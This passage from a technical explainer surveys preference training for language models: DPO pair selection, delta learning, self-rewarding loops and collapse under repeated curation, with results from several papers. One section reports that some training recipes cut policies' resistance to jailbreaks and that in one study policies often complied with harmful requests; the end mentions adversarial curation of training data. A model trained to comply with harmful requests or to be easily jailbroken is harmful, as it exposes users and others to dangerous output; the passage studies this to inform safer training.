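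DPO also needs less information than reward estimation does. To move the policy towards correct answers, a pair only has to show that correctness is good, not how much it matters relative to other features. A pair with an obvious winner usually indicates the right direction, and the policy can then move further in that direction than the chosen response did.

The bold-section experiment shows that preference training can push a feature too far. The pairs favored more bold sections but set no limit, since the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy separates the two kinds of response. After training, one answer to a question about graph theory had almost every word in bold. Three headings may make an answer easier to read than two, but 81 make it nearly unreadable. The same can happen to any feature that is more common in chosen responses, whether or not it made them better. A benchmark that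 checks only final answers would miss most of these changes.

### Weighing the gap against everything else that differs

Huang and Goyal designed a score to favour pairs with a large quality gap and few other differences. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

DCRM = (σ(Δr) − 0.5) / (Δe + Δp + 1)

Δr is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Δe is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and Δp is the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model assigns them. For small gaps the numerator is about a quarter of Δr, so the score is roughly the quality gained per unit of distance between the responses. If the distance between two long responses doubles and the reward gap stays the same, the score halves.

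For Llama-2-7B-Chat, pairs of its own samples averaged 4.54 on the paper's scale. Pairs with one response by Gemma and one by Mistral averaged 1.13 when a reward model picked the winner and 0.43 when Gemma always won. Across datasets, the average score correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The score's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, which also uses an automatic judge, and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

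The researchers also used the DCRM score to choose pairs. Five responses each from Gemma and Mistral make 25 possible pairs with one response from each model. Picking the pair with the largest reward gap gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a length-controlled win rate of 16.20% and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 21.72%. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM raised these to 16.82% and 24.53%. When the pairs came from the policy's own samples, using DCRM added two points for the smaller Llama and almost nothing for the larger, whose samples were already similar. Choosing the closest pair of Llama-2's own samples, regardless of reward gap, gave a win rate of only 14.81%, compared with 22.41% for the full score.

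To test what the policies learned, the researchers had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between two responses, then calculated the share that were relevant to quality and in the right direction. In the training pairs for Llama-2, the share was 42% when both responses were its own samples and 36% when Gemma's response was always labeled as better. Between Llama-2's answers before and after training, the shares were 30% and 19%. The policy trained on fixed labels had picked up more incidental features than the modest difference between the datasets would suggest.

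The paper's main table and appendix differ on the smaller Llama's win rate with fixed labels. The main table gives 10.31% for pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses, but the appendix gives 17.79% for those pairs and 10.31% for pairs of Gemma and Llama 3 responses. If the appendix is right, this policy's win rate was about two points lower with fixed labels than with the reward model's labels, rather than nearly ten, and was still higher than before training.

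### Other models, and a failure to match judged data

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using the delta recipe to train a released reasoning model. Further fine-tuning on reasoning traces by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so it seemed unlikely to improve through more imitation. The developers then used Qwen3 32B's traces as chosen responses and paired them with the lowest-quality responses they could arrange, and the contrast gave a useful training signal.

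Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much weaker results. They started from a preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. They then had pairs of models from a single family rewrite all the responses, and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the rewritten versions lowered it by an average of 0.14. Six other policies, with up to 8 billion parameters, all improved with the original data. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, three of the six got worse and the other three stayed about level or gained much less.

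They attribute this to habits of the two authors that reveal the label. Suppose a feature such as a heading appears in a share p_c of the chosen author's responses and a share p_r of the rejected author's. Someone who sees only that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses headings 70% of the time and the other 30%, headings alone predict which response was chosen with 70% accuracy, and adding more pairs from the same two models does not change that. When many models write the responses, a model that often uses headings is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so headings predict the choice less accurately.

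Sampling temperature also affects this clue. Curci and colleagues sampled at 0.2 throughout. If a single token decided whether to use a heading, and the shares of 70% and 30% applied to every prompt at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would change them to 98.6% and 1.4%. The heading alone would then reveal the label in nearly every pair. It is unknown whether a higher temperature would have helped.

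Their measurements fit this explanation. On GSM8K prompts, a classifier given only formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs, scored 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). During training, policies learned to rank the single-pair data correctly much more often than the judged data, but training on it gave worse benchmark results. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of four policies. For Gemma-2-2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All the policies still scored well below their results with judged data, so the models' writing habits may not be the only problem.

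It is unclear why Geng and colleagues did so much better, though length may be part of the reason. In their best dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), whereas Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. But pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias and also gave poor results. The relabelling experiment came closest to testing directly whether the perfect link between a response's author and its label does harm. GPT-4o's labels broke that link by reversing about a fifth of the pairs, but the average did not improve, so the link did no visible harm in that dataset. Much of the conflicting evidence comes from smaller or older policies, and neither team trained the other's policies on its own data. Curci and colleagues note that *Olmo 3* found that judged pairs and size-labelled pairs complement each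 other.

### The contrast with the safety experiment

In *More is Less*, policies became far more likely to give harmful answers when an outside model wrote every chosen response and the policy wrote every rejected one. The delta recipe has the same perfect link between author and label. It did well on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and in the safety experiment too the averages on general benchmarks hardly changed. A fair comparison needs the delta-trained policies' safety scores, which Geng and colleagues report in an appendix. Higher is better in both columns:

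| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. The dataset with the best general results caused the largest loss of resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers suggest this happened because the preferred responses came from Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1, where higher is more resistant). This cannot explain the whole pattern, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), yet preferring its responses still lowered the policy's score by eight points. Tülu 3's judged pairs, written by many models, also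 lowered resistance, so fixed labels are not the only cause either. The researchers attribute the losses to the prompts that all the datasets shared, which may have given few chances to show a useful difference in safety.

The two studies still differ on plain harmful requests, which the delta-trained policies kept refusing but the policies in *More is Less* often complied with. A difference in starting refusal rates may explain this. Tülu-3-8B-SFT refused 96% of such requests before delta training, but the starting rates in *More is Less* are unknown.

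Which model writes the rejected responses may also matter. In *More is Less*, the policy wrote them, so training lowered the probability of its own refusals along with its harmful answers. The policy also wrote the rejected responses in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' failure with GPT-4-turbo. In the delta recipe, a small outside model wrote them. A developer could test this explanation by keeping the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changing only which model writes the rejected ones. None of these studies ran that test for safety.

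The models' shared family is a weaker explanation. Two Qwen models probably write more alike than GPT-4o and a small policy do, but Curci and colleagues could tell responses from models in the same family apart by formatting alone.

Finally, the training differed. Geng and colleagues used one epoch and a version of DPO that divides each log-probability change by the response's length, with a β of 5 or 10. *More is Less* used three epochs and a β of 0.1. In the earlier example of two 300-token responses that differ in style, ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 cuts the strength of the update, 1 − a, to about 0.01. With the length-adjusted loss and a β of 5, it falls only to 0.32, so the policy keeps learning from a pair it can already separate by style. Training settings are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, because Curci and colleagues also used the length-adjusted loss and still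 got poor results from single pairs of authors.

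## Repeated rounds in which the model learns from its own responses

A developer can repeat the cycle of sampling, labelling and training, so that each round's responses come from the policy trained in the previous round. In the two-round experiments with PairRM as the labeller, Llama gained as much from its second round on its own responses as from its first. Over more rounds, the responses get better but also tend to become more alike, which makes them harder to judge. In some recipes the policy also labels the responses, so its labelling errors can carry over from one round to the next.

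### People comparing each new version

Anthropic ran an early loop of this kind with human labellers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how crowdworkers talked to models with 52 billion parameters and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The team collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages:

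- 44,000 from the starting model
- 52,000 from a system that usually drew 16 samples and showed the ones a reward model scored highest
- 22,000 from models trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks

The researchers were concerned that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, which would limit the diversity of the new data. They therefore let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the model at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. They call this a partial remedy and do not measure how much variety it restored. In another of their tests, the gender biases of the large trained models closely resembled those of ordinary language models at a lower temperature, which is consistent with the concern.

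The responses improved from stage to stage but became harder to rank. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time in the first stage, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. The later comparisons were still useful. In a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained on 44,000 comparisons drawn evenly from all three stages over one trained on the same number from the first stage alone. The mixed data contained both better responses and responses from more models, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

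Meta's labellers had the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer chat models to write responses as they became available. Over time, labellers rated far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" and fewer as "significantly better". The paper attributes this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good responses. Reduced variety may also have contributed, because two samples that take the same approach are hard to tell apart whatever their quality. Reduced variety would also fit with the higher sampling temperature that suited the trained model. Meta was hiring more labellers and collecting longer conversations at the same time, and either change could have affected the ratings.

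Near-ties make labelling less productive if developers discard them. Bai and colleagues, for example, left out every comparison in which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference. A developer who follows this rule pays for more judgements per usable pair as responses become more alike.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the human labellers from the loop. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from a public dataset, Open Assistant, and on 1,630 examples of how to score a response. Another version of the model had written these scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The resulting model then went through two rounds of DPO, each with these steps:

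1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.
3. The policy scores each response three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Prompts on which the two scores are equal drop out.

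The judge prompt awards a response up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering much of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being well organised, and showing expert knowledge without padding. The model must briefly justify its score before giving it. Before any training in scoring, the model using this prompt ranked 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people had, compared with only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality as multiple-choice options.

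The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The AlpacaEval win rates below are not corrected for length:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
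| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and the later versions again did better. The model's mathematics did not improve, which they attribute to a shortage of reasoning tasks among the original prompts.

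The last row is the most striking, because the model seems to have become a better judge without further training in judging. But the three-point gain is small for a test of this size. If the 541 evaluation examples are single responses, they form roughly 500 pairs, and the standard error of each figure is nearly two points. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off in practice, and they tested only this one model.

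### How much the labels can add

Information theory offers a way to count what each round adds. The entropy of a comparison, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the first response wins. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is, and therefore the most that can be learned from it. A comparison carries 1 bit if both responses are equally likely to win, and 0.47 bits if one of them wins 90% of the time. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The limit is still 4.6 bits, rather than 6, when the ranking is split into six pairs, because the results of some pairs follow from the others.

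Disagreement between people lowers these figures. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If each response were equally likely to be preferred, a crowdworker's label would give about 0.05 bits of information about which response a researcher would choose.

The policy's own responses add no information about human preferences beyond what its parameters already contain, because they depend only on the prompt, those parameters and random numbers. Any new information has to come from the labels. In Yuan and colleagues' two DPO rounds, the model labelled all 10,906 pairs itself, so the labels added none either. Human labels would have added at most one bit per pair, or less than 1.4 kilobytes in total.

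Some outside information entered the experiment by other routes. People wrote the original examples and the judge's criteria, and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training. Picking one of eight checkpoints, for example, adds at most 3 bits of information.

A model can improve without new information if it doesn't yet make full use of the information it has. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. If the model can tell a correct response from an incorrect one 80% of the time, its right labels outweigh its wrong ones, as in the delta recipe, and training on them improves the policy. At 50% accuracy, the right and wrong labels would cancel out. Yuan and colleagues' model was well above 50%, but they measured its accuracy on responses written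 by people, which probably differ from each other more than two samples from one model do.

The bit count is a poor measure of how useful a label is. If a labeller tosses a coin to decide between two near-identical responses, the label has a full bit of entropy, but the policy learns nothing from it. The predictable verdict on A and D in the sky example carries only 0.13 bits, yet it is useful for training. The claim that responses add nothing holds only for the policy's own text, because other models' responses reflect the preferences their developers trained them on. This is one reason the delta recipe can work without a labeller.

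The argument also does not establish a limit on what self-labelling can achieve, since nobody knows how much a model has already learned about human preferences from its training text. Its main implication is that further rounds of self-labelling provide no evidence that would correct the model's consistent errors, such as overrating long answers.

### When the model's verdicts are unreliable

Smaller models may not judge responses well enough for the loop to work. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. When these models scored responses through a judge prompt, performance fell starting in the first round. The team therefore scored responses by the reward implied by DPO, with the initial model as the reference. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and trained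 on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

The table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. For the last row, an outside reward model with access to the correct answers supplied the labels.

| Source of labels | Llama 2: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
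| The model itself, with CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Outside reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Llama 2 lost nine points in two rounds when trained on its own labels but gained ten with outside labels, even though it wrote all the responses in both cases. The implied reward measures how earlier training has changed the model. Before the first round, that training consisted of about 3,400 human-written examples and had raised Llama 2's average by only 0.1 points, so the change in its probabilities probably contained little information about which answers were correct.

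The researchers also had successive versions of Llama 3 rank the same five responses, and the versions agreed so little that the labels were close to noise by this measure. On average, two versions put 39% of pairs in the same order in the first comparison and 46% in the second, while random rankings would agree on 50%. They picked the same best and worst response for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with 5% by chance.

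CREAM uses the agreement rate C to weaken the labels. In training, it gives weight C to each pair's original labels and weight 1 − C to the swapped labels. At the first step, this multiplies the ordinary update by 2C − 1, so an agreement rate of 0.73 reduces it to 46% of its usual size. With this method, agreement between successive versions of Llama 3 was 0.73 and then 0.92, and both models finished above their starting scores. But a judge with a stable bias also labels pairs consistently, so high agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly.

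*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. At the exact minimum of the loss, training doubles the difference in log-probability between any two responses. This squares the ratio of their probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature.

Whether this helps depends on the prompt. If a correct answer has a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers have 5% each, one round raises the correct answer's probability to 91%. In the three-response example from the discussion of temperature, however, a round would make the usual answer A even more common and the better answer B rarer. The model's probabilities do not indicate whether its most likely answer is the best one.

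### Chosen and rejected responses that grow alike

Even a competent judge has smaller differences to judge by when the responses become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the self-rewarding procedure on Llama-3.1-8B for four DPO rounds, with seven responses per prompt. They used GPT-4o mini to score the pairs from every round on the same scale. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its initial size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

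They argue that DPO eventually stops working because the representations of the chosen and rejected responses converge. They prove that the difference between the chosen and rejected terms in the DPO gradient is at most a constant times the distance between these representations, so the difference vanishes as the distance approaches zero. In their experiment, however, training slowed but did not stop, and the win rate rose in every round.

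Their remedy takes rejected responses from the past and chosen ones from the "future". Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary future model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model scores the best of these above the chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response.
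5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

A round now includes two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary ones. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding (%) | With past responses (%) | With past and future responses (%) |
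|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.73 | 8.73 | 8.73 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 14.35 | 20.48 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 20.96 | 27.94 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 24.75 | n/a |
| 4 | 19.92 | 25.73 | n/a |

(The paper gives the figure of 20.48 in its main results but 24.08 in a later comparison.)

Past responses account for nearly six of the eight points between the first and last methods. In round one, the current and initial models are the same, so using past responses only means picking the worst of 14 samples instead of seven. Past responses add about one point in that round and seven by round three. One would expect this increase if the main problem is that the current model's samples become too similar.

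The initial model's responses contain no new information about human preferences, so the gain must come from making better use of the same judge. A judge that often errs when comparing two similar responses can still distinguish a much-improved answer from an early one. Better labels from an outside judge, AutoJ-13B, also improved both the ordinary and the temporal method, and the temporal method remained ahead.

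The pairs also resemble those in the delta recipe, because a newer version of the model writes the chosen response and an older one often writes the rejected one. Training on them could exaggerate any habit, useful or not, that the model has acquired since the start. Its answers became somewhat longer than with ordinary self-rewarding. But some of the gain was in substance, since accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary method.

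Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, an earlier method that always treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the current model's answer as rejected. After four rounds of SPIN, the model's win rate was 8.93%, almost the same as at the start. Pairing existing answers with the policy's own in this way also gave poor results in the safety experiment.

The benefit of the temporal method over ordinary self-rewarding varied with the model. When the researchers compared the best round of each method, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.53% to 34.01% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35.57% to 38.70% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 3.37% to 3.41% for Llama-3.2-3B. This smallest model had also gained almost nothing from ordinary self-rewarding. The researchers acknowledge that their method can only amplify an improvement that self-rewarding already produces.

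### What repeated selection does to variety

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where repeated selection leads in an idealised case. A model generates K samples, someone picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. There are no rejected samples. The chance of picking a sample is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, as in the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. If K is very large and the next model learns perfectly, the probability of sample x becomes

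pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the current model's samples. After t rounds, the probability of x is its starting probability times exp(t · r(x)), rescaled. This is the formula for the ideal policy in the derivation of DPO, with β equal to 1/t, so the starting model has less influence after each round.

The three-response example shows the effect. If the reward is each response's quality (1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C), the probabilities change as follows:

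| Rounds | A | B | C | Average quality | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.05 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.336 | 0.006 | 1.32 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.581 | 0.000 | 1.58 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.000 | 1.79 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 1.97 | 7% |

Variety increases at first because the better answer, B, becomes more common, but variety then disappears. By round five, two draws are the same 93% of the time, so the developer has few pairs left to label. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), and that variance shrinks towards zero as the loop uses up the differences in quality between samples that it relies on to improve the model.

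Responses with exactly the same reward keep their original proportions, so in theory only less-preferred responses disappear. But small differences in reward accumulate over the rounds. Suppose a secular and a religious reply to the message about loss start out equally likely, and the picker's reward for the religious one is 0.1 lower. The secular reply is 2.7 times as likely after 10 rounds and 148 times as likely after 50.

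An experiment with images shows a similar accumulation. The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained it for ten rounds on selected samples. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. Although this reward was not designed to favour any class, the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated pictures became steadily more unequal.

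Mixing in other data at every round limits the collapse. In the three-response example, if half of each round's training data comes from the starting model and half from the picks, the probabilities settle at 0.57 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.03 for C. Two draws still differ 51% of the time, but the average quality levels off at 1.35. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with a mixture, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value. If the share of picks is small enough, the model also stays within a fixed distance of the mixed-in data. In the image experiment, a mixture of two-thirds real pictures and one-third picks kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

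Outside data can also introduce responses that the loop would never produce. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with a quality of 3, which the starting model never writes. Selection multiplies a response's existing probability, so D's stays at zero however many rounds follow. If half of the training data comes from an outside source that contains 79% A, 15% B, 5% C and 1% D, the picker raises D's share of the model's output until it eventually settles near 40%.

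These results apply only loosely to self-rewarding language models. The proofs assume a fixed reward, whereas a self-rewarding model's scores change as it trains. Training on one response can also teach a language model to write another that it has never sampled, and DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses as well as raising that of chosen ones. However, the ideal DPO policies compound in the same way when each round uses its starting policy as the reference model. With a β of 0.1, one round trained to the exact minimum of the loss would equal ten rounds of selection, although real training stops well short of that minimum.

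Outside data may not be enough if an attacker manipulates which samples go into the next round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a follow-up on CIFAR-10, found that adding real pictures under such an attack moved the generator's output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not undo the attack.
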